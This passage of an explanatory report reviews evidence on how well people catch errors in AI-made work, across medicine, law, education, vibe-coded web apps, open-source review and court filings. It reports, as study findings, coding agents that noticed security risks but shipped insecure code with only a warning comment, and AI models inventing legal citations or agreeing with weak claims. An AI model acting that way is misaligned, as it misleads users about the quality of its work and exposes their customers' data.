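The best measure of expert detection outside medicine comes from education. In *EduPanel* (2026), a team of three AI agents evaluated videos of teaching, and the researchers planted errors in the evaluations. Education experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct findings. They caught 51 per cent of false positives, where the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40 per cent of false negatives, where it missed something that was there. Omissions are hard to see because nothing on the page looks wrong. The Merrimack Valley plan, which left out the sensing lines, had the same kind of defect.

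Programmers who know that they are reviewing AI-written code do not necessarily examine it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of working programmers as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, in which the researchers had planted faults. One group saw some passages labelled as AI-written, and the other saw the same passages without labels. The label led to longer reviews but not to closer scrutiny.

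Volume may be a bigger problem than labels. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects used in AI research. Throughout the period, human colleagues formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. But by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 46 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on these changes as they had in early 2024, and 36 per cent as many on changes that used AI. In the formula for released defects, c held steady while the effort behind r fell. The study was observational, and better code or automated checks might also have left reviewers with less to say.

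Researchers have asked lawyers about checking AI work more often than they have tested how well lawyers do it. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that invented cases are easier to catch than misleading summaries of real ones. One lawyer described asking a legal database's AI whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The AI cited a real case that did not support its answer. The lawyer had to read the case to find this out, so such a check takes about as long as the research the AI was supposed to save.

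People may check AI output more after finding an error in it. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. But they may have found the fabrications because they already checked more.

Engineering has hardly any experiments of this kind. The closest is by Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan of San Diego State University, who gave GPT-5 sketches of five beam and frame problems, three times each, and described the results in STRUCTURE magazine. The model read the drawings correctly and wrote its own programs to solve the problems, but its answers were often wrong, some of them by a lot. It also got some problems right on one attempt and wrong on another.

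That article tests the model and not its users, and newer models may well do better. The two engineers found the errors by solving every problem by hand and, when their answer differed from GPT-5's, confirming theirs with a different hand method. A homeowner could not do that, but could ask the same question three times and notice that the answers disagree. This would have exposed some of the errors, though not any that the model made every time.

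### How much a credential adds

No experiment appears to have given the same faulty AI work to licensed professionals and to lay people and counted how many errors each group caught. Comparing separate experiments is a poor substitute, because the tasks, the errors and what counts as catching an error differ between them.

| Source | Who checked | What they checked | Result when the AI was wrong |
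|---|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 members of the public | Medical advice | Called 58% of it inaccurate |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Study participants | Law school test answers | Corrected 47.5% |
| *EduPanel* | Education experts | Evaluations of teaching | Caught 44% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | Dermatology answers | Kept their own right answer 65% of the time |
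| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists, by experience | Mammogram ratings | Rated 20% to 46% correctly |

The professionals' rates overlap with the lay people's, but a credential may still make a difference, because the professionals had harder tasks and the lay people in Denecke and Gabarron's survey judged short answers about familiar complaints. The professionals missed a third or more of the errors in each of these experiments, which suggests that having a qualified reviewer is far from a guarantee that errors will be caught.

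Shekar and colleagues showed the same answers to physicians and lay readers, but the physicians' ratings defined which answers were inaccurate, so the physicians were right by definition. The study of radiologists allows a cleaner comparison, though only within one profession. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right 2.3 times as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The two groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience helped mainly in rejecting wrong suggestions.

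For code, a professional job title may matter less than one would expect. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), whose reviewers were mostly master's students, cites an earlier replication of a study on storing passwords, which compared computer science students, freelancers and company developers. The replication found that the students were a valid proxy for professionals in security experiments. Since these students had training in computer science, the finding is not evidence about the value of training.

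A reviewer can also make AI output worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the group without it. The physicians therefore failed to use much of what the model got right, and giving them the final decision lost more good answers than it saved. The written cases made the task easier for the model, though, because somebody had already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. Bean and colleagues found that lay users struggle with this step.

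The participants in these experiments knew that no patient would suffer and no board would discipline them, so the experiments cannot test whether doctors check more carefully when they must sign than when they are filling in a questionnaire. The experiments also leave out conditions of real work, such as a long queue and a tool that has been right for weeks. Half of the cases in the Pakistan trial contained deliberate errors. A reviewer who meets one error in 50 cases may stop looking, which would make r lower in practice than in the trial.

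A direct comparison would be cheap to run. Researchers could give the same AI-made house plans, some with an undersized beam, to licensed engineers, builders and homeowners, and tell half of the engineers that they would have to sign the plans. Comparing engineers with homeowners would show how much the credential helps people catch the error, and comparing the two groups of engineers would show how much having to sign helps.

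### AI checking people, and AI checking AI

AI can also check people's work. The largest test of this took place in Nairobi, where OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, put a tool called AI Consult into ordinary use (Korom et al., *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). GPT-4o read the clinician's notes during the visit and alerted the clinician only when it found a likely problem. The clinician still made every decision.

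The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed records from the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better showed no clear difference. The reviewers worked from written records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the study covered real care on a much larger scale than any of the written-case experiments, and it used a model that is now two generations old.

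Asking for an AI's opinion after forming one's own has no proven advantage over asking for it first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. The doctor and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone in either case.

AI can also help people review other AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95 per cent range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.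 A lay person using AI to produce work could use the same method, but the trial included only physicians, and a beginner might not know what to do about a red light.

Automated review does not always reduce people's work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, which comments on proposed code changes before a human decides whether to accept them. They compared 689 project maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not. Those who adopted it then handled about 10 per cent more proposed changes and wrote or received about 14 per cent more review comments on each. Changes from human accounts were merged into the project slightly faster, while those from automated accounts took longer. The study did not measure missed bugs, and maintainers may have adopted the tool just as their projects were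 getting busier.

A checker that raises too many false alarms also moves the work back to people. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5 did best when it could search for the cases itself, and caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of warnings that are right (precision), was 55.0 per cent:

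F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A recall of 84.4 per cent and an F1 of 55.0 per cent imply a precision of about 41 per cent, so roughly six warnings in ten were wrong. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm by looking up the case, but someone without legal training may delete a good citation or, after several false alarms, ignore a correct warning. All five models struggled with subtler errors, and GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues add that people without a subscription to a commercial legal database are at a disadvantage. Many people who represent themselves in court will lack such a subscription.

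## Software: measurements of what people build and submit with AI

Someone who builds a web application with AI can put it online the same day without anyone's approval. Programmers need no licence, and app stores check phone apps but not websites. The share of this work that a qualified person reviews, c in the formula for released defects, may therefore be close to zero. Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers submit changes, but a maintainer, someone with permission to change the project's code, decides whether to accept each one. Researchers have measured AI-made work in published applications and in open-source projects. For companies, the best evidence is older and concerns approval in general.

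### Flaws in live applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 vibe-coded applications live on the internet. They found the applications by searching GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, for traces of two AI tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a configuration folder with a recognisable name. Lovable, a service that builds applications from a conversation, is listed as the author in the page's hidden data.

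The search returned 74,800 projects. The researchers removed those that were tiny, enormous or barely documented. They then kept only projects in which AI had made the first recorded change and at least 90 per cent of both the later changes and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. The 200 were a random sample of the 984 web applications that were live.

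Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, or 2,125 after the researchers merged duplicates. An AI agent then tried a harmless attack on the live site for each one, and two of the researchers checked the reports that this test did not rule out. They counted a flaw only if both thought an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186. Two outside experts who audited 20 of the projects without seeing the results found no flaws that the researchers had missed.

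Raw counts from a scanner are weak evidence, since 44 per cent of the distinct candidates failed the checking. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reported 970 security issues in seven small prototypes, but that number came from a single automated tool.

Of the 200 applications, 182, or 91.0 per cent, had at least one flaw, and those 182 had a median of six. The researchers rated 65.77 per cent of the flaws as critical or high in severity. Three types made up 60 per cent of the total:

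- Broken access control, in 64 per cent of applications, means that the program does not properly check whether a visitor may see or change something.
- Injection, in 54 per cent, means that the program treats text typed by a visitor as a command, for example to its database.
- Authentication failures, in 51.5 per cent, mean that the program does not properly check who the visitor is.

In one application, the AI left a note to add a password check later but never added one, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that person.

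In 55.5 per cent of the flaws, the AI did not apply a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form. Another 15 per cent came from designs meant to look good in a demonstration, and 8 per cent from weakening a protection to fix a visible error. In 6 per cent, the AI left a step to the user, who did not take it. One AI system saved copies of a database on the assumption that the user would keep them out of the public code, but the user published them, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

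### Who the makers were, and what to compare them with

Deng and colleagues did not measure the makers' skill, so their study cannot show what share were lay people. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that both professional developers and people who cannot program now vibe code. Deng and colleagues' sample probably leans toward people with some technical knowledge, because it includes only projects whose makers put the code and documentation on GitHub. Someone who built a booking page for their salon on Lovable and never thought about the code would probably not be in it.

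Claude Code runs from a command line, which is more natural for programmers, whereas Lovable needs only a conversation. The researchers analysed the two groups separately and found flaws about equally common in both. Perhaps skill makes little difference when the maker does not read the code, or perhaps each group included both experts and beginners. Testing these explanations would require surveying the makers.

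There is also no fair comparison with ordinary software. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that tracks web security, in which 3.74 per cent of applications had broken access control. They warn against comparing this directly with the 64 per cent, because the data differ in scope and in how testers looked for flaws. Four AI audits with full access to the code might find a serious flaw in most small websites that people wrote by hand. In the experiment with GitHub's Copilot assistant, no participant wrote a fully secure program, with or without AI. The 91 per cent is good evidence that people are publishing insecure applications, but it doesn't show that AI made them less secure than they would have been without it.

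AI has certainly increased the number of applications, N in the formula. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new ones a day in early 2026. Deng and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the web applications they studied on GitHub had gone live. At that rate, about 11,000 of Lovable's new applications would reach the public each day. Many will have no visitors and nothing worth stealing. A severity rating describes what an attacker could do, but the harm also depends on what data the application holds and how many people use it.

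### Instructions that reduced the flaws

The researchers also tested what might have prevented the flaws. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an AI agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, 1,680 runs in all, and checked whether the flaw returned. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model.

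| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Asked for code that was "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Gave the agent a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Used a stronger model | 55 | 26.2% |
| Used a weaker model | 83 | 39.5% |
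| Gave detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The most effective change was a phrase that any beginner could type. But beginners have to know that it matters, so it would help more people if AI companies built it in. The general request to review the changes barely helped, perhaps because it did not mention security. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent had noticed the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. Instead of fixing the flaw, it often left a warning or comment, which is useful only to a maker who understands it.

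Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. The researchers think the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement about security. This suggests that people should not copy technical specifications they don't understand into a request. It does not show that professional programmers build less secure applications, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves.

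These tests checked only whether one known flaw came back, so they could have missed others in the new code. In 22 per cent of the combinations of flaw and condition, the same request produced secure code on some attempts and insecure code on others. A maker who tests an application once and finds it sound has therefore learned little about whether the next version will be sound.

### Exposed data

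Some of these flaws have exposed real people's information. An official vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, describes sites built with Lovable whose databases did not adequately restrict which rows each visitor could read, so strangers could read users' data without logging in. The record rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Waseem and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 170 Lovable applications whose setup exposed sensitive data, probably because of the same weakness.

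Deng and colleagues found a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information. Another flaw let an attacker run commands on the server and take full control of it. A clinic with a software department would normally have someone check such a site before patients used it.

Neither case shows that a lay person built the application. The published accounts of both describe data that strangers could have taken, but don't report that anyone took it. Small operators may never know if someone did. Of the 200 audited applications, 28.5 per cent had flaws in security logging, which records events that would help an owner find out afterwards who had gained access. Counts of known thefts will therefore miss some.

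### Open-source maintainers under pressure

People who want to change an open-source project submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a maintainer can merge into the project or close. AI makes a plausible pull request much quicker to write, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, still has to read it.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 2026) measured the effect of AI tools on 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues (reports of bugs or requests for features). They used data from before 2025 to predict what would have happened without the spread of AI tools, then compared the prediction with what did happen. Pull requests rose in 2025 and the share that maintainers merged fell. The share fell most among people who contributed only once, whose merge rate was 18.18 per cent below the prediction.

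This method has no comparison group of projects without AI, so anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed. The researchers also did not label individual pull requests as AI-made in this analysis. But maintainers' accounts, which they collected from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for project mentors, support the same conclusion. Some maintainers described pull requests with invented screenshots, and one wrote that "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code".

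This burden has led some projects to end or restrict ways for outsiders to contribute. In January 2026 the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended a six-year program that paid people for finding security flaws. The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Other projects accept contributions by invitation only.

Projects that shut out strangers lose little code in the short run. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which casual contributors were almost half of all contributors to popular projects but made under 2 per cent of the changes. The projects lose more later, because newcomers are the people who might become maintainers. Afroz and colleagues also quote mentors who said that a beginner's mistakes used to show them what the beginner had misunderstood, and that AI-written code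 hides this.

AI-generated code takes more work to review, even when the code is worth having. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In their own survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, respondents did not consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject code. They wanted a limited change with a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. These expectations are close to what engineering boards mean by responsible charge, although no law requires them. The survey recorded respondents' views, not what they had done in practice.

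### What maintainers reject

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers consider worthless, using titles or labels that included "slop" or a similar term. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 and closed half of the rest within about six and a half hours.

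Most maintainers have no such label, so the true number is higher. The sample is also uneven, because two projects supplied 42 per cent of it.

Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, mostly in those two projects. When they did give reasons, sometimes several for one pull request, the most common was a breach of the project's AI policy (141), followed by changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122) and simply that the work looked AI-generated (117). Maintainers also cited pointless changes (92), the author's profile (82) and duplicates of other pull requests (76). They cited demonstrated defects less often, such as a fix that did not work (64) or code that would not build (42).

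Maintainers therefore reject much of this work for reasons that have little to do with whether the code is correct. That is sensible when they can spot a careless submission in a minute and would need an hour to test it, but they probably reject some sound changes too. Only 4.1 per cent of authors protested, which might mean that few rejections were unfair or that few authors cared.

Software maintainers look for signs that someone competent took care over a submission, much as a permit office checks for an engineer's seal. With AI, polished writing and neat code no longer show that anyone did. Raskin and colleagues found that two-thirds of the rejected pull requests were linked to a related issue. Good contributors also link to issues, so the link did little to help maintainers tell good submissions from bad ones.

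### Merged without comment

Projects also accept a great deal of AI-assisted work, often with less discussion than human work gets. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of pull requests from the same projects over the same period: those people wrote with an AI agent, those AI agents wrote alone, and those with no sign of AI. The study defined an owner as anyone who had written lines still in the project just before its first AI-assisted pull request, and split the owners into a top and a bottom half.

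| Who opened the pull request | Share merged | Merged ones with no feedback from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top owners, no AI | 89.7% | 15% | 2.3 days |
| Non-owners, no AI | 78.4% | 23% | 3.7 days |
| Top owners with AI | 73.2% | 61% | 1.0 day |
| Non-owners with AI | 84.8% | 87% | 0.2 days |
| AI agent alone | 55.3% | 2% | 2.4 days |

Without AI, maintainers accept more work from people they know, as expected, but with AI the pattern reverses and non-owners have a higher merge rate than owners. The non-owners' work with AI was also merged within about four hours on average, usually without comment from anyone else.

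Gao and colleagues did not analyse the reasons, though they suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks. Another possible explanation, based on their figures, is that many of the non-owners were new team members with permission to merge their own changes, not strangers. About 1,800 people opened the AI-assisted pull requests, an average of 13 each, compared with about seven each for people working without AI. If many of them were team members, that would explain why non-owners with AI did so well even though Afroz and colleagues found that maintainers were rejecting more work from one-time contributors.

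Of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI, 79 per cent had no feedback from another person, compared with 20 per cent of those written without AI. A maintainer may have read some of them and merged them without commenting. But if many people were approving their own work, c has fallen for this group even in projects that have a gate. The study did not measure whether the merged code had more defects.

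### What a Linux developer signs

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has for years required a written sign-off, a "Signed-off-by" line, on every change. In *What about trust?*, a comment on the news site LWN, laurent.pinchart (2025) pointed out that the line certifies that the person wrote the change or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open-source code. The signer accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, which deals with where the code came from and doesn't promise that the code works.

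Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the origin of the code. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own line and take full responsibility. An AI system that looks for bugs must try to demonstrate each non-trivial one, and must never send anything to the maintainers itself. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the document came out with Linux 7.0.

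These duties go well beyond the certificate, since they require the signer to review the code as well as attest to where it came from. The certificate has also become harder to sign with confidence, because AI models sometimes reproduce code from their training data, and a person who did not write the code may be unable to tell whether it belongs to someone else.

The Linux kernel's sign-off line names a person, and maintainers can refuse a change that lacks it. Signing requires no credential, so a careless signer risks only their reputation. Maintainers provide the second check. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in the Linux kernel documentation, asks contributors to name their tools, describe the prompts and be able to defend everything they submit. If a contributor can't defend the work, maintainers may reject it without detailed review.

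A separate line, "Assisted-by", disclosed the use of AI and at first named the model. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed dropping the names because they gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. According to the message that introduced the change, at least one maintainer had been deleting the tags before accepting code. Another proposal, in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, would have removed the requirement altogether. The maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h) objected in the same thread. He did not care about the wording but wanted to keep the tag as a sign that a change "needs to be evaluated differently" from one made only by a person.

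In August 2026 the Linux kernel documentation still included a request for the tag, in the shorter form "Assisted-by: LLM". By November the section about it was gone, but the ban on AI agents signing remained. The dispute was about how reviewers should divide their attention. The tag can help them check AI-assisted code more carefully, but only if contributors are honest and reviewers act on it. The programmers in the eye-tracking experiment did not look more closely at code with such a label.

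### Rules in other projects

The Linux approach is now common among projects that have rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations, including Linux, for a total of 281.

Of these projects, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 per cent forbid it. Two-thirds (67.3 per cent) require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, testing and being able to explain the code, and 48.8 per cent require contributors to disclose AI use. In 43.4 per cent, the policy states that the human contributor is responsible for the work, and no policy says otherwise. Many projects are stricter about conversation than about code, and 27.8 per cent ban AI-written comments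 and discussion.

Projects have conflicting rules about disclosing AI use. The maintainers of Requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any tag that names an AI as co-author and to take ownership of every line. The FreeCAD project asks contributors to disclose AI use in both the pull request and each recorded change.

The policies are also very new and change often. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 separate policy files, of which 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised half of them. The most common penalties are closing the pull request and banning the user. Some projects also publish the names of offenders, which is the closest open source comes to a licensing board's list of disciplined members.

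A written rule does not show how people behave. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9 per cent of pull requests, but the sample consisted of contributions that maintainers already disliked, and not every project asked for disclosure. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found more disclosure and fuller discussion in projects that had adopted a policy. Projects that write policies may already have had more attentive maintainers, so the policy may not be the cause.

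### Approval inside companies

Companies can require staff to get approval, but outsiders rarely learn how well the requirement works. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon memo required a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that there was no such requirement and that no incident had involved AI-written code. Because Amazon disputes the report, the episode is poor evidence that AI code causes failures or that senior approval prevents them.

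A rule like the one in the memo would treat seniority as a credential, with the senior engineer acting as the person who seals the drawings. Its value would depend on whether that engineer had time to read the changes properly, as with the office that had 5,000 plans to review.

The most relevant research on company approvals predates AI coding agents. DORA, a research programme now at Google, surveys software professionals about how their teams work and how well they deliver. In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams whose changes needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released software more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Such approval was unrelated to the share of changes that failed. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, did better overall. DORA's 2019 report again found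 no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes.

These are surveys, so the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to report. A company may also have set up an approval board because its releases kept failing, which would hide some of the board's benefit. DORA counts a change as failed if it visibly damages a service and needs repair. A missing access check can remain in a program for years without counting as a failure, so the findings are better evidence about outages than about security.

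DORA's findings count only against approval by people far from the work. The evidence on review by colleagues who know the code is more favourable. Rahman and colleagues summarise earlier research in which review coverage, participation and the reviewer's expertise were all associated with software quality after release. In a well-known 2014 study of three large open-source projects, Shane McIntosh and colleagues estimated that components had up to two extra defects after release when few of their changes were reviewed, and up to five extra when reviewers took little part. Participation mattered more than coverage, which suggests that requiring approval for every change does little if reviewers don't engage with the code. The study was observational, and the poorly reviewed components may have had other problems that explain the extra defects.

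Review also catches some kinds of defect better than others. In 2009 Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius reported that about three-quarters of the problems found in code reviews concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, not what the program visibly did. Finding such problems is valuable in a program that a team will maintain for years, but much less so in an application that one person built in a week and may never open again.

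Security flaws are harder to spot, partly because many are omissions. In a 2022 experiment with 150 participants, Larissa Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and that adding a checklist brought no significant further gain. So a rule that tells reviewers to look for security flaws may catch more of them than one that only requires a second person's approval. Prompting the AI can also help someone working alone. In Deng and colleagues' tests, asking for production-ready code cut the rate at which known flaws came back by more than half.

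## Court records: people representing themselves with AI

American courts, unlike most companies, keep public records of the work they receive. Researchers can therefore count the cases people bring without a lawyer, estimate how many of the documents AI helped write, and see how the cases ended.

### More people suing without a lawyer

Two 2026 studies cover civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million cases from the 2005 fiscal year onward. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. Cases with a self-represented litigant averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number of other cases hardly changed. Almost all the growth came from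 plaintiffs, the people who start lawsuits.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same result in 2.8 million cases from 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3 per cent of cases before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and in 16.9 per cent afterwards.

Neither study can prove that AI caused the rise, since everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no comparison group. The pattern does fit AI, because Shah and Levy found the growth in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and almost none in areas such as patents. However, Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the study neglects other causes, and MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports the objection that self-representation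 also rose around the Great Recession. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the rate stable through that period. Australia's Federal Court has seen a similar jump, from 477 self-represented proceedings to 861 in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), but the court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

### How much of the writing comes from AI

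To look for AI directly, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. It flagged 1.0 per cent of complaints in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18.0 per cent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 24 per cent.

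The sample of 1,600 documents includes complaints filed by lawyers, although Georgetown Law describes the documents as self-represented people's filings. Lawyers are over-represented because the researchers used an archive that relies on uploads, mostly from attorneys, journalists and legal researchers. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the 18 per cent figure is probably too low for them.

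Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, in 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025 about civil rights or a mixed group of other federal statutes. He scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how often it used words typical of AI. He then measured how far the share of high-scoring complaints rose above its level before ChatGPT. It rose 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on a court's standard form. With stricter and looser cut-offs for a high score, the free-form increase ranged from 10.3 to 15.4 points. The method can estimate overall AI use but cannot identify it in a particular complaint, and some people naturally write in the style it flags.

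These flagged complaints are too few to account for the whole rise in self-representation. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards. The extra cases make up 35 per cent of the later total, more than twice the share that Cohen-Sasson attributes to AI drafting. Some of the other new plaintiffs may have asked AI for advice and then written the complaint themselves, and some may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

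State courts, which handle more than 90 per cent of American cases, show much heavier use of AI. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's AI research institute HAI, describes a study of complaints in four of these courts. In Santa Clara County, California, signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. Among self-represented people there, the share rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The share among lawyers was about a third.

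The Stanford researchers also showed that such figures can vary widely with a detector's settings. One detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara complaints. The researchers calibrated their own method with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, because they could be fairly sure AI had written those filings. Shah and Levy's single false alarm is reassuring about their detector's settings, but it doesn't show how many AI-written complaints the detector missed.

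### How the cases ended

Shah and Levy found little change in how often self-represented litigants win, settle or have their cases dismissed. Wins and settlements should have risen if AI helped people make better cases, and dismissals should have risen if it mainly encouraged hopeless ones.

| Self-represented cases in federal court | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
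| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |

The outcomes in the table are for cases that ended within 180 days of filing. This allows a fair comparison between recent and older cases but leaves out long disputes. The share of cases that ended that quickly did not change either. Each case did generate more work, as the last row shows in docket entries, which are recorded events such as motions, replies and orders. Because there were also more cases, the total number of early entries from self-represented cases in each court was 158 per cent higher by mid-2025 than before AI. Cases with lawyers also had 23 per cent more entries each.

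The percentages stayed stable while the number of cases grew substantially, so more people got settlements. Early settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Early dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, so for each additional settlement, judges had to deal with more than two additional dismissals. The data do not include settlement terms, so some settlements may have paid people what they were owed, and others may have paid a weak claimant to drop the case.

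Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged as looking AI-written did worse than others. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the others, and 47.8 per cent ended before the defendant had answered, against 39.0 per cent. There was no detectable difference in how often plaintiffs won, but only 47 of the flagged cases had a clear judgment for either side. The flagged complaints also contained 37 per cent more legal citations per thousand words, which made them look more professional.

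This is weak evidence that using AI harms a person's case. AI may have led people with weaker claims to sue, and a chatbot that agrees with its user could make a poor claim seem strong. Many recent cases are also still open, and those that finish early are more likely to end in dismissal. A fair test would randomly give some self-represented litigants AI help and compare their results with those of the rest.

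### Invented citations, with and without a lawyer

AI models sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, or attribute to real ones quotations and rulings they do not contain. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court dealt with such material. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184 cases in it worldwide as of October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Self-represented litigants were responsible for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587, a split of about 60 to 40. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found the same split in June, when the American total was 1,058.

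A lawyer's signature clearly does not keep invented cases out of court. But if self-represented people account for 60 per cent of these errors and only about 17 per cent of cases, errors are found about seven times as often per case when a litigant has no lawyer. In Santa Clara, self-represented people were also about twice as likely to use AI. Adjusting for that reduces the gap to roughly three to one.

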